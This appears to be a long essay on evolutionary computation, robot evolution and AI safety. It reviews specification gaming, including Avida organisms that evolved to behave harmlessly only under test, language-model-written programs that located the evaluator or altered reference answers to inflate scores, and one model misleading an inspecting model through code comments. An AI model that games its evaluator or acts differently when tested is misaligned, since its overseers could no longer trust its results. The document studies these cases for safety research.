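Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. He randomized the test inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing. In the end, he tracked copying rates along each line of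 descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The checkpoint destroyed fast copiers that behaved the same way everywhere and spared any whose mutations happened to halt them in the test. In terms of the earlier calculation, evaders left more successors because of the control measure, as Müller and colleagues predict for imperfect control. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, refers to these organisms' "understanding of the test", but this explanation doesn't require anything in the experiment to represent Ofria or his purpose.

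Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception would build up unnoticed. In Ofria's experiment, behaviour that misled the test did build up, at least for a while. Ofria noticed because he was also watching copying speed in the main population. With the checkpoint alone, he would have seen only organisms that seemed compliant. Repeating the test would have caught some organisms more reliably than others. An organism that performs a task half the time has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests in a row, but one that performs it a twentieth of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten.

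### Competition without a score

Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, was a virtual computer filled with programs that copied themselves. It had no fitness function. Faulty copying constantly produced mutations, and the system killed off the oldest programs or those that made the most errors. A complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened.

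Parasites evolved in Tierra, a simulation of programs that copy themselves. A program jumped to an instruction by searching for a matching pattern, called a template, and the match could lie in a neighbour's code. Some mutants had lost the instructions for copying themselves but carried templates that matched a neighbour's copying routine, so they used that routine instead. They spread because their shorter code took less computation to copy.

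Hosts escaped the parasites when their templates no longer matched, and then parasites with new matches evolved. Hyper-parasites came next, which captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Other programs cooperated with identical neighbours by running parts of each other's code, until cheaters evolved and stole the cooperators' processors.

This supports what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict for ecosystem scenarios. But Ray's design still determined much of what happened. Parasites could spread only because his rules let one program run another's code, and his system decided which programs died. The programs exploited each other inside the virtual computer, which is far from escaping human control.

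### Which cases a better score would fix

| Cause | Example | Remedy | Would a better score be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly stated score | Sims's falling creatures | measure self-propelled movement | yes, once somebody sees the fault |
| Simulator flaw | Feldt's aircraft brake | correct the force calculation | no, the score already asked for a gentle stop |
| Recognisable test | Ofria's organisms | track copying rates along each line of descent | no, the test measured the right thing in the wrong place |
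| Competition among replicators | Ray's parasites | restrict copying, or access to other programs' code | no, there was no score |

The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convenience. GenProg's comparison with the correct answers was sensible, but someone also had to protect the files. Dharna and colleagues sometimes classify a case by how researchers fixed it. In one game of hide-and-seek, simulated agents won by running away forever, and the experimenters both built walls and penalised agents that went too far.

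Even if the score measures exactly what the designers want, evolution may also favour designs whose mutated copies still work. Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with evolved programs that filled up with useless code. Suppose a program has ten working instructions and each mutation changes one instruction at random. Every mutation then changes a working instruction. With 90 useless instructions added, only one mutation in ten does. The longer program performs no better, but more of its offspring work, so length spreads through the population. Penalising length would shorten the programs, but designs that survive copying well would still have an advantage that nobody wrote into the score.

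### Reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) connects these cases to a list of safety problems for machine learning in general. One of these problems is reward hacking, the machine-learning term for specification gaming. If the fitness function rewards a cleaning robot for every mess it removes, the robot may make new messes to clean up.

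Negative side effects are a different problem, in which the robot achieves its goal but does damage on the way, such as breaking a vase. Almost none of the collected stories involve this problem because, as Lehman points out, simulated worlds usually contain only what the task needs, so there is nothing valuable to break. The lack of such accidents in simulation is therefore very weak evidence that a robot would avoid them in an office.

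Safe exploration is the problem of learning without catastrophic trials, and it remains even if the fitness function is perfect. A heavy penalty for breaking vases affects selection only after a robot has broken one. A safe parent can also have unsafe offspring, because a random mutation can turn a good walking controller into one that makes the robot fall.

According to Lehman, experimenters usually deal with reward hacking by trial and error. They try a score, see a ridiculous result, patch the score and try again. In simulation this wastes only time and computing power, but in embodied evolution each failed attempt happens in the real world.

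Lehman suggests using human judges during evolution instead of a fixed formula, though he notes that people tire of the work. People can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a robotic claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a single controller improves by trial and error, but a breeder who picks parents by watching videos would face the same problem.

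### Search guided by language models

Some recent systems, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, use a language model to write the mutations. The evolving design is a computer program, and a separate program called the evaluator scores each new version. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

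Specification gaming still occurs with better mutations. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, made discoveries about a long-standing problem in combinatorics. But Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that it also produced code that found the reference answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. GenProg gamed its task in a similar but cruder way, by deleting files.

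*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a subtler case from AlphaEvolve. The task was to find a function that measures progress in a step-by-step procedure for simplifying geometric shapes. In the first few runs, some functions relied on signals that changed with time, such as the number of objects the procedure had created, which goes up whether or not the shape is getting simpler.

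*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (October 2026) reports cheating on a cloud computing scheduling task. The researchers read through programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that some searched the running software for the evaluator, used it to test candidate answers, and submitted whichever scored highest. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while the cheats typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. The filter is practical, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and miss any cheat with a modest score.

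Evolution makes such cheats harder to contain because they can reproduce. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one cheat with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. It proposes using a second AI agent to read each successful program and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. Unlike phenotypic evaluation, this checks how the design works, but the inspector can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed simple code required difficult skills, which misled the second. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

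The same kind of search now produces robot bodies. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a system that evaluates 25 simulated bodies per generation, 15 proposed by a language model and ten produced by ordinary mutation. The paper warns that the designs may exploit artefacts of the simulator, and recommends engineering review and stress tests before anybody builds one. That precaution is reasonable given the record, but the warning is not evidence that these particular designs exploit such artefacts.

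### How far anecdotes can be trusted

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Iida's assurance that evolving robots will always stay within expected boundaries is hard to reconcile with Krcah's pole or Feldt's brake, at least for behaviour in simulation. The cases can also show how a failure comes about, Ofria's especially, because each repair tested his explanation.

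The collection can't show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their stories that surprise is common, but they had no count of the experiments that went as planned. The 90 submissions would represent 9 per cent of 1,000 experiments, but less than 0.1 per cent of 100,000. People are also more likely to remember surprises than routine runs, and the organisers then selected the best of the remembered stories.

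There are also biases in the other direction. Lehman thinks that reward hacking is under-reported, because it looks like the experimenter's mistake and happens before the final version of the experiment. The collection also leaves out any trick that went unnoticed, since nobody could submit it. Hindsight is another bias, because Sims's falling creatures seem predictable to anyone who already knows what happened.

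The sequel is only partly independent confirmation. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from more than 100 researchers, and it mostly leaves out experiments staged to provoke bad behaviour. But Lehman and Clune helped to write both collections, and the newer one also selects cases for being surprising. It extends the pattern to other kinds of machine learning but doesn't provide the missing count.

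*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, argues against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. It says reports should state the number of independent runs, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Few of the collected stories include all of this. Krcah's towers, for instance, appeared "occasionally". Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but such a survey would measure people's expectations as much as the behaviour of evolved designs.

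## Repeated experiments on how predictable evolved behaviour is

Collections of surprising designs leave out the runs in which nothing surprising happened. Some researchers avoid this problem by running the same evolutionary process many times and counting every outcome. Each run, or replicate, uses the same robots, arena, scoring rule and mutation rate but different random numbers, so any differences in outcome are due to chance.

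An engineer might want to forecast the score a population will reach, the kind of behaviour that will produce it, or the mechanism in the controller behind that behaviour. A safety inspector would also want to forecast rare failures, such as a robot doing something dangerous in one trial in 10,000. These four forecasts need separate evidence, because a population can be predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another. For example, the maze robots that Floreano and Keller describe could drive in either direction, and the scoring rule did not reward one direction over the other. In all three populations, the best robots drove towards the side that had more sensors. An engineer could have forecast this, because robots driving the other way hit more corners. The best robots' driving speed was much harder to forecast.

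### Lights near food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave simulated robots a way to help or mislead each other. Ten robots searched a square arena, three metres across, with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost a point if it was on the poison disc.

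Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food was a disadvantage, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

The genotype set the strengths of 30 connections in a small neural network, all random at the start. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

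| Robots in a colony | Selection picks | What evolved | Effect of having lights on the colony's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | best colonies | light near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | higher |
| identical | best individuals | light near food or near poison, with 3 late switches to food | higher |
| unrelated | best colonies | light near food or near poison, with 1 late switch to food | higher |
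| unrelated | best individuals | light away from food in all 20 runs | lower |

Foraging improved greatly in every combination, so a rise in scores could safely have been forecast. The kind of behaviour was harder to forecast. With identical robots and colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and in seven of them the robots avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored 260 on average and those that signalled poison scored 197, so forecasting the score accurately required knowing which signal would evolve.

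None of these 20 populations changed its signal during the last 200 generations, even though signalling food worked better. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response to the signal, would have done worse than its neighbours. Chance events early in a run therefore had permanent effects.

Unrelated robots selected individually behaved more predictably. In all 20 populations they tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 the robots still approached blue light, which could draw them away from the food. These colonies foraged less well than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots first flashed at random, which made blue light a useful guide because successful robots crowded round the food, and that later robots could then reduce competition by flashing elsewhere.

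Deception evolved in all these runs, in networks with only 30 connections, because misleading the others raised a robot's score. The robots misled each other but not the researchers, who could see that the colonies were doing worse. The deception therefore did not build up unnoticed, which is the possibility that Boudry and Friederich doubt. The researchers could also prevent it by selecting whole colonies or making the robots in each colony identical. This is good evidence that breeders can influence whether deception evolves, provided they know which conditions favour it.

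### Robots that stopped giving the food away

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They again used 100 groups of ten robots, 500 generations and 20 replicates. In a first experiment, they forced every robot to flash at random half the time. Within a few generations, blue light became brighter near the food because robots gathered there, and the robots evolved to approach the light.

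In the main experiment the flashing could evolve too. To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those four proportions, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

information = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

The result is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the same one. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. The result would be about that high if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent.

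The crowding then put robots that flashed beside the food at a disadvantage. Robots evolved to flash less there than elsewhere, and the information their flashing gave fell steeply until about generation 46. The 2007 paper called much the same behaviour deceptive, while this one describes it as concealment, so people can correctly predict what the robots will do and still disagree about what to call it.

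The information that the robots' lights gave about the food never fell to zero. As the lights became less informative, robots paid less attention to them, so flashing near the food did a robot less harm and selection against it weakened. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through a run, flashing near the food fell by a third. However, the lights stayed about as informative because more robots reached the food.

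Individual robots also varied a lot around these averages. Among the 200,000 robots in the last ten generations of all the replicates, 61.5 per cent never flashed near the food, but 11.2 per cent flashed there more than half the time, which advertised the food instead of concealing it. A breeder who wants to rely on a behaviour therefore has to test each robot they plan to use, even if the population's average is the same in every run.

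### When altruism evolves

The most precise forecasts came from a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It says that a behaviour which costs the individual but helps others will spread if

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the total benefit to the others, and r is their genetic relatedness, meaning how much more similar they are to the helper than average members of the population are. (This r has nothing to do with the number of successors per evader in the earlier calculation.)

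*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Eight robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward worth c, or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward worth b. The researchers could set both values exactly, which biologists can rarely do with animals.

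The researchers controlled relatedness (r) by copying genotypes. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one unrelated robot, 21 of the 28 possible pairs are copies of each other, so r = 21/28 = 0.75. If a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared item 4 points, a robot that shares gives up 1 point, but on average 0.75 × 4 = 3 points go to robots with the same genotype, so sharing should spread. If r is 0.25 and a kept item is worth 3 points, the robot gives up 3 points and only 0.25 × 4 = 1 point goes to copies on average, so sharing should die out.

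The team tested five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). It ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times, for a total of 500 populations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Altruism always evolved when r was greater than c/b, and robots kept nearly all the food when r was smaller. A few exceptions persisted in both cases because mutation kept producing them.

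The rule worked even though the effects of individual mutations were hard to predict. In tests on robots from two of the combinations, over 40 per cent of single moderate mutations changed foraging performance by more than 25 per cent. In almost 60 per cent of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on another gene. People could therefore forecast the kind of behaviour without understanding the networks that produced it.

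The forecast was much less useful when r equalled c/b, because selection then favoured neither sharing food nor keeping it. Average sharing stayed close to the initial 50 per cent, but the populations diverged. The variance that Waibel and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so one population might share most of its food and another very little.

Other experiments support the general pattern. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots without memory evolved in pairs for 500 generations. Unrelated partners helped each other very little in all ten simulations, but clones evolved to help each other at high rates. Floreano and Keller also report that robots learned to push large tokens together in all 20 replicates when there was nothing else to push. When small tokens were also available,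 unrelated robots always specialised in those, because a small token earned a robot just as much and was easier to move.

### A complex function in 23 of 50 populations

Evolution is harder to forecast when success depends on a long chain of mutations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs. As in Ofria's experiment on copying speed, programs reproduced faster if they performed certain tasks, which in this case were logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Performing it multiplied a program's speed by 32, while the two easiest functions each doubled it.

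Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. If those 50 are a random sample of what the process can produce, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate. With a proportion p = 0.46, n = 50 populations and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

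= (0.498 ± 0.143) / 1.077

which is about 33 to 60 per cent. If someone repeated the whole experiment, the new set of 50 would probably contain between about 13 and 33 successes. But a forecast for any single population would be little better than a coin toss.

The rate also depended heavily on what else earned a reward.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Evolved EQU | 95% interval for the rate |
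|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | 50 | 23 | 33–60% |
| EQU, with one or two simpler functions left out | 360 | 124 | 30–39% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0–7% |

The middle row combines 36 different reward schemes with ten populations each, so its interval is only a rough guide, but the contrast with the bottom row is clear. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could develop. People who know which intermediate steps are rewarded can therefore forecast the outcome much better than people who know only the final goal.

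The populations that evolved EQU took very different routes to it. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, where a step is a birth in which the offspring's genotype differed from its parent's. The first programs to perform it needed between 17 and 43 instructions to do so. No single simpler function was present in every parent of these programs. An inspector who had worked out how one program performed EQU could not assume that the next one worked the same way.

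One lineage shows that current performance can be misleading. Lenski and colleagues traced it mutation by mutation and found that EQU first appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's reproductive rate by more than half. Only two programs had that genotype, and a breeder would have had good reason to discard them. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program with EQU, the program lost EQU.

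### Surroundings, tasks and bodies

Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, found it surprisingly hard to make robots evolve differently by changing their environment, although animals do evolve differently in different environments. They evolved simulated robots made of blocks, hinges and touch sensors, and measured their bodies, controllers and behaviour. They report that, of all the environments they tried, only those in the paper led to different robots. In unpublished experiments, some of which they describe in a supplement, very different environments produced the same type of robot.

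Anyone who read only the main results would therefore overestimate how often a change of environment matters. Miras and colleagues suspect their environments were too simple compared with nature. Until somebody tests richer ones, it is unclear whether such robots are insensitive to their surroundings or have just not been exposed to a change that affects them.

The same body can also keep reappearing for more than one reason. In earlier experiments with the same system, the team selected only for unusual bodies, but most robots still had just one or two limbs because mutation and recombination tended to produce that shape. Robots selected for locomotion looked like snakes too. To test whether the snakes were merely easy to produce, the researchers then rewarded variety and extra limbs. The bodies became more diverse but moved less well, so the snake shape was probably a good solution to the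 task. Such checks matter for forecasting because a body that is merely easy to produce may disappear if the construction rules change.

The order in which robots encounter environments can also affect how they evolve. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes simulations by Corucci and colleagues in which soft robots evolved on land or in water and were then moved to the other. Starting on land hindered the evolution of swimming, while starting in water had some benefits for the evolution of walking. These effects could not be predicted from the present environment alone.

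Evolved robots can improve even on harder tasks. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021) evolved bodies on flat ground, on ground with randomly generated obstacles, and on the same rough ground with a box to push to a target. Average fitness roughly tripled in the first two settings and doubled in the third. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* (Miras, Ferrante and Eiben, 2020) describes a genotype that specifies several possible bodies and controllers. The surroundings determine which of them develops, and this can happen at any time in the robot's life. Such robots performed better, but a person who inspected one in a single environment would see only part of what its genotype could produce.

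The recent paper *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* helps explain why the winning body can vary between runs. It examined robots of at most nine blocks, a set small enough to study systematically. The researchers evolved controllers for 300 generations to estimate how well each body could perform. The overall ranking of bodies settled as the controllers improved, but the order of the best ones took longer to emerge. The researchers infer that selection between the top bodies would be random early in a run. It may therefore be easier to predict that evolution will fail to pick the bodies with the most potential than to predict which body will win.

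A population can also become uniform around a mediocre design. One cause is the mismatch between new bodies and inherited controllers, which reduces variety, according to *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*. Similarity among the robots in one run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will produce the same robot.

*Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) measures variety among good designs directly. It first trains each controller for a long time so that the bodies can be compared fairly. It then takes the top 5 per cent of bodies across all its experiments and calculates the average number of edits needed to turn one into another. A high value gives designers more choice, but it also means that someone could forecast the performance of the best robots quite well and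 still have little idea what they will look like.

### What the averages leave out

None of these experiments were designed to measure rare failures, and most of their statistics would not reveal them. Floreano and colleagues averaged the performance of 100 colonies over the last 50 generations, which gave one number per replicate. Waibel and colleagues averaged 200 groups over ten generations. A robot that did something disastrous once in 10,000 trials would hardly affect either average. Mitri and colleagues did publish the whole distribution for 200,000 robots, but it shows how often they flashed rather than how often they malfunctioned.

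The closest thing to a failure count comes from the methods of the altruism study. Waibel and colleagues tested 4,000 evolved robots from each of two combinations in 100 trials, then mutated them and tested them again. In one combination, 39 robots (about 1 per cent) collected no food in at least one of the two rounds, and in the other, 152 (about 4 per cent) did. The researchers left these robots out of the comparison because a robot that delivers no food has nothing to share. They were useless but not dangerous, and some may have failed only because of the mutation.

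Twenty replicates are also too few to reveal unusual runs reliably. If 5 per cent of runs produced a population with a serious fault, a set of 20 replicates would have a 36 per cent chance of including no such run.

### Outside a fixed arena

These experiments were predictable partly because people had fixed the arena, the score and the rules of reproduction. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* calls the method "robot husbandry" because it models artificial selection, usually in sparse surroundings and over few generations. The numbers should therefore apply only to very similar processes. For instance, the 46 per cent for EQU does not show how often a robot will evolve some other complex ability.

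Evolved behaviour is much harder to predict when the robots are part of each other's environment. Floreano and Keller describe populations of 80 predators and 80 prey that evolved against each other for 100 generations, in ten simulated replicates. Predators scored by catching prey quickly, and prey by staying free. The prey could move twice as fast as the predators, which could see much further.

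In one replicate the prey first evolved to drive fast, and the predators evolved to intercept them. The prey then began waiting and backing away, and later racing along the walls, until predators evolved that waited for them against a wall. No strategy remained stable, although the score never changed. An observer could reasonably have forecast continual change, but not which strategy would be winning in generation 100.

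The predators also lost their ability to avoid walls, which nobody had intended. At one stage they caught prey so quickly that they rarely reached a wall, so selection no longer preserved the ability. The loss did not show in their scores, because they were catching prey better than before. If the prey had suddenly become harder to catch, robots that had looked excellent would again have failed to avoid walls.

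Like Tierra, some robot simulations have no score. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016), robots reproduce when two come close together, and each birth kills a randomly chosen robot. Genotypes that reproduce too slowly disappear. This is closer to an ecosystem scenario than the foraging experiments are, but the programmer still writes the rules for birth and death and keeps the population from growing. Robots outside a simulation could run out of parts, find new ones or meet people who interfere, and any of these would change what selection favours.

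General rules may transfer better than particular numbers. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) applies Hamilton's reasoning to robots that exchange parts of their controllers while they work. It reports that such robots can give up some of their chances of survival to help the robots they share information with. It also argues that a swarm performs its user's task better when what benefits each robot also benefits the group. Designers could use this to encourage cooperation before they release a swarm. But Waibel and colleagues knew r, b and c because they had set them. In a working swarm, relatedness depends on which robots meet, and costs and benefits depend on what the robots find, so people would have to keep measuring all three as the robots evolved.

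## Experiments with physical robots: transfer from simulation and reproduction

The robots that flashed blue lights and shared food existed only in a simulator. A physical robot's feet can slip and its motors can wear out, whether or not the programmer allowed for that. Somebody also has to find the parts and assemble them. Experiments with physical robots therefore give evidence about whether a design behaves as predicted once built, and how close robots are to reproducing without people.

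### Why good designs fail on a real floor

No simulator is perfect, but engineers usually know which parts of theirs are unreliable and avoid designs that depend on them. Nothing makes an evolutionary algorithm avoid such designs, as Mouret, Koos and Doncieux point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013).

They measured the resulting reality gap on a four-legged robot built from a kit. It had eight motors, and one formula set the angle of each:

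angle of motor i at time t = 75° × (dᵢ·p₁ − p₂·sin(2πt − φᵢ))

Evolution could change only p₁ and p₂, two numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets the position around which the joints swing, and the second sets how far they swing. The fixed values dᵢ and φᵢ make diagonal pairs of legs lean in opposite directions and the lower joint of each leg lag a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

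In ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The standard deviation was 55 millimetres in simulation and 425 in reality, so gaits that performed similarly in simulation varied widely on the real robot.

Most of the gap came from two weaknesses of the simulator. It modelled the contact between foot and floor too crudely to predict slipping. It was also less accurate for unstable gaits, because small errors grow when a robot is always close to falling.

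With only two numbers to vary, the team could map almost every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the real robot, and interpolated between them. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak, and the good regions of the two maps overlapped in just a small area. Many gaits in that area covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand. But the simulated score did not rank these gaits above those that worked only in simulation, so evolution did not favour them.

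Mapping a more complicated robot this way would take too long. At the same resolution, a gait described by four numbers would need about 30 million trials, or almost ten years of non-stop walking.

### Hiding the simulator's errors in noise

Researchers can avoid the gap between simulation and reality by evolving controllers on the real robot. But *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that time limits the number of trials and the hardware wears out. More detailed simulators help up to a point, but they run more slowly, and simulating a fluid can take longer than watching a real one.

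In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed surrounding the badly modelled parts of a simulation with an "envelope of noise". The simulator varies those parts at random, so that no design can rely on them. Suppose one gait covers 150 centimetres if the floor is exactly as slippery as the programmer assumed, but only 20 otherwise, and another gait covers 90 centimetres on any floor. An ordinary simulation would select the first gait. If the simulator instead picks one of three levels of slipperiness at random for each trial, including the assumed one, the first gait averages (150 + 20 + 20) / 3, or about 63 centimetres, and the second is selected.

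Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot. Mouret and his co-authors object that he gave no general method for deciding what to vary or by how much, so experimenters needed a lot of trial and error. Noise in the wrong place may also fail to prevent an exploit. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and varying the friction may not stop a design from using the bounce.

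### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux chose to leave the errors in the simulator and have the program learn which gaits the simulator predicts well. Their transferability method works like this:

1. The simulator runs each gait and records how far the robot went, how high its centre was on average and which way it faced at the end.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers test one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. The program compares the robot's real path with its simulated path, point by point, and adds up the squared distances. The smaller the total, the better the gait transfers.
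3. For gaits that nobody has tested, the program predicts this error from the tested gaits, giving more weight to those that behaved similarly in simulation.
4. Selection then uses two scores, simulated distance and predicted transferability, and favours gaits that no other gait beats on both.
5. After 200 generations of 40 gaits, the researchers take the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted transferability is above a threshold they have set.

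The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average. If tested gaits had errors e₁, e₂ and so on, and lie at distances d₁, d₂ and so on from the new gait in terms of the three recorded measurements, a common version of the formula is

predicted error = (e₁/d₁² + e₂/d₂² + …) / (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + …)

If a new gait is at distance 1 from a tested gait with an error of 10 and at distance 3 from another with an error of 40, its predicted error is 13.

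With about ten tests on the real robot, the method found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation. These gaits also went further on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives. One alternative was to evolve directly on the robot, limited to 20 tests. Another was to evolve in simulation and then fine-tune on the robot, which helped but still gave much worse results. Mouret and colleagues also tried learning to predict fitness, which was no better than evolving on the robot. They argue that predicting fitness is harder than recognising a gait that won't transfer, because the program in effect has to reproduce what the simulator does, whereas a simple rule may be enough to recognise such a gait.

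The method sacrificed some performance, as it found neither the best possible gait in simulation nor the best in reality, each of which covered about 1,500 millimetres. The task was also easy, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. The team reports similar results in a second experiment, which *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) says used a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze.

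The method helps people who want to check a robot before building it, because it favours designs whose behaviour the simulator can predict. But the predictor is also a model with errors, and selection can favour a gait because the predictor is wrong about it. Tests on the real robot correct such mistakes only for the kinds of gait tested, and they are far too few to find rare faults.

### Robots that ran outdoors

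In March 2026, robots made of jointed black sticks ran across beaches and lawns. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) presented them as the first robots to walk outdoors after evolving in a computer. According to the announcement, an algorithm created new designs by combining or mutating old ones and kept the best performers. VICE's *Scientists Taught an AI to ‘Evolve’ Robots* described thousands of machines competing under Darwinian rules.

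In their own paper, *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), Yu, Matthews and colleagues describe searching for bodies with a method that involves no parents, mutation or recombination. *PNAS* published the work in March 2026.

Their building block is a module with two rigid links joined by a sphere, which contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board. Each module has 18 docking points, and two modules can join at any of three angles. That allows 435 different robots with two modules and roughly 100 billion with five. The team generated 500,000 random bodies and trained a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts which untried bodies are worth testing. The simulator tests one, and the result updates the model before the next test. These bodies therefore did not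 evolve in the usual sense.

People also had more influence on the bodies than the announcement suggests. For the three-module robot, the team restricted the search to roughly symmetrical bodies with pairs of legs, inspired by legged animals. The compression limited the search too. When the team fed it a four-legged robot they had designed by hand, it returned one with a longer spine and only one hind leg, and they could not find the original in the compressed space.

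Reinforcement learning produced the controllers. Each candidate body practised walking for 400,000 time steps, about five and a half hours of simulated time. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* therefore gives the wrong impression of the speed. The university's announcement uses that phrase for an earlier robot from the same laboratory, which could only walk across a table.

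Yu and colleagues used domain randomisation, a descendant of Jakobi's noise, to cross the reality gap. The simulator randomly varied the robot's mass, shape, friction and motors and added noise to its sensor readings. It also repeated the previous command half the time to imitate delays in the wireless connection. The team began with a narrow range of variation, because a robot that faced too much early on might learn just to stand still. It then widened the range before moving the controllers to the hardware, where they needed no further training.

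People then assembled three robots, with three, four and five modules. Films show such robots crossing sand, mud, grass, tree roots, gravel and bricks. This is good evidence that a body and gait found in simulation can work outdoors, but films of successful runs don't show how often the robots get stuck. When a robot tips too far, a second controller takes over for 1.5 to 5 seconds to help it recover, which the university called instinctive. A single module jumps outdoors simply because its motor moves to random angles.

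The announcement also calls each module a complete robot with its own computer. The modules could have run their own controllers, but for convenience a remote computer calculated every movement in these experiments and sent commands over Wi-Fi 20 times a second. Switching off that computer would have cut off the robot's instructions.

### What happened when the robots lost their legs

The most alarming reports concerned damage. The robots had learned to cope with damage beforehand, but Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, wrote that they "figure out new ways of moving" after losing limbs, which would mean that they change themselves while in use.

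The damaged robot was the four-legged one that people had designed, not one of the bodies from the search. Yu and colleagues trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for versions that had lost one leg, both hind legs or all four. They recorded how the robots moved under these controllers and trained a single transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate all of the controllers. The transformer receives the last three seconds of sensor readings and commands, which differ depending on which legs are missing, and produces the next command. Its connections do not change after training.

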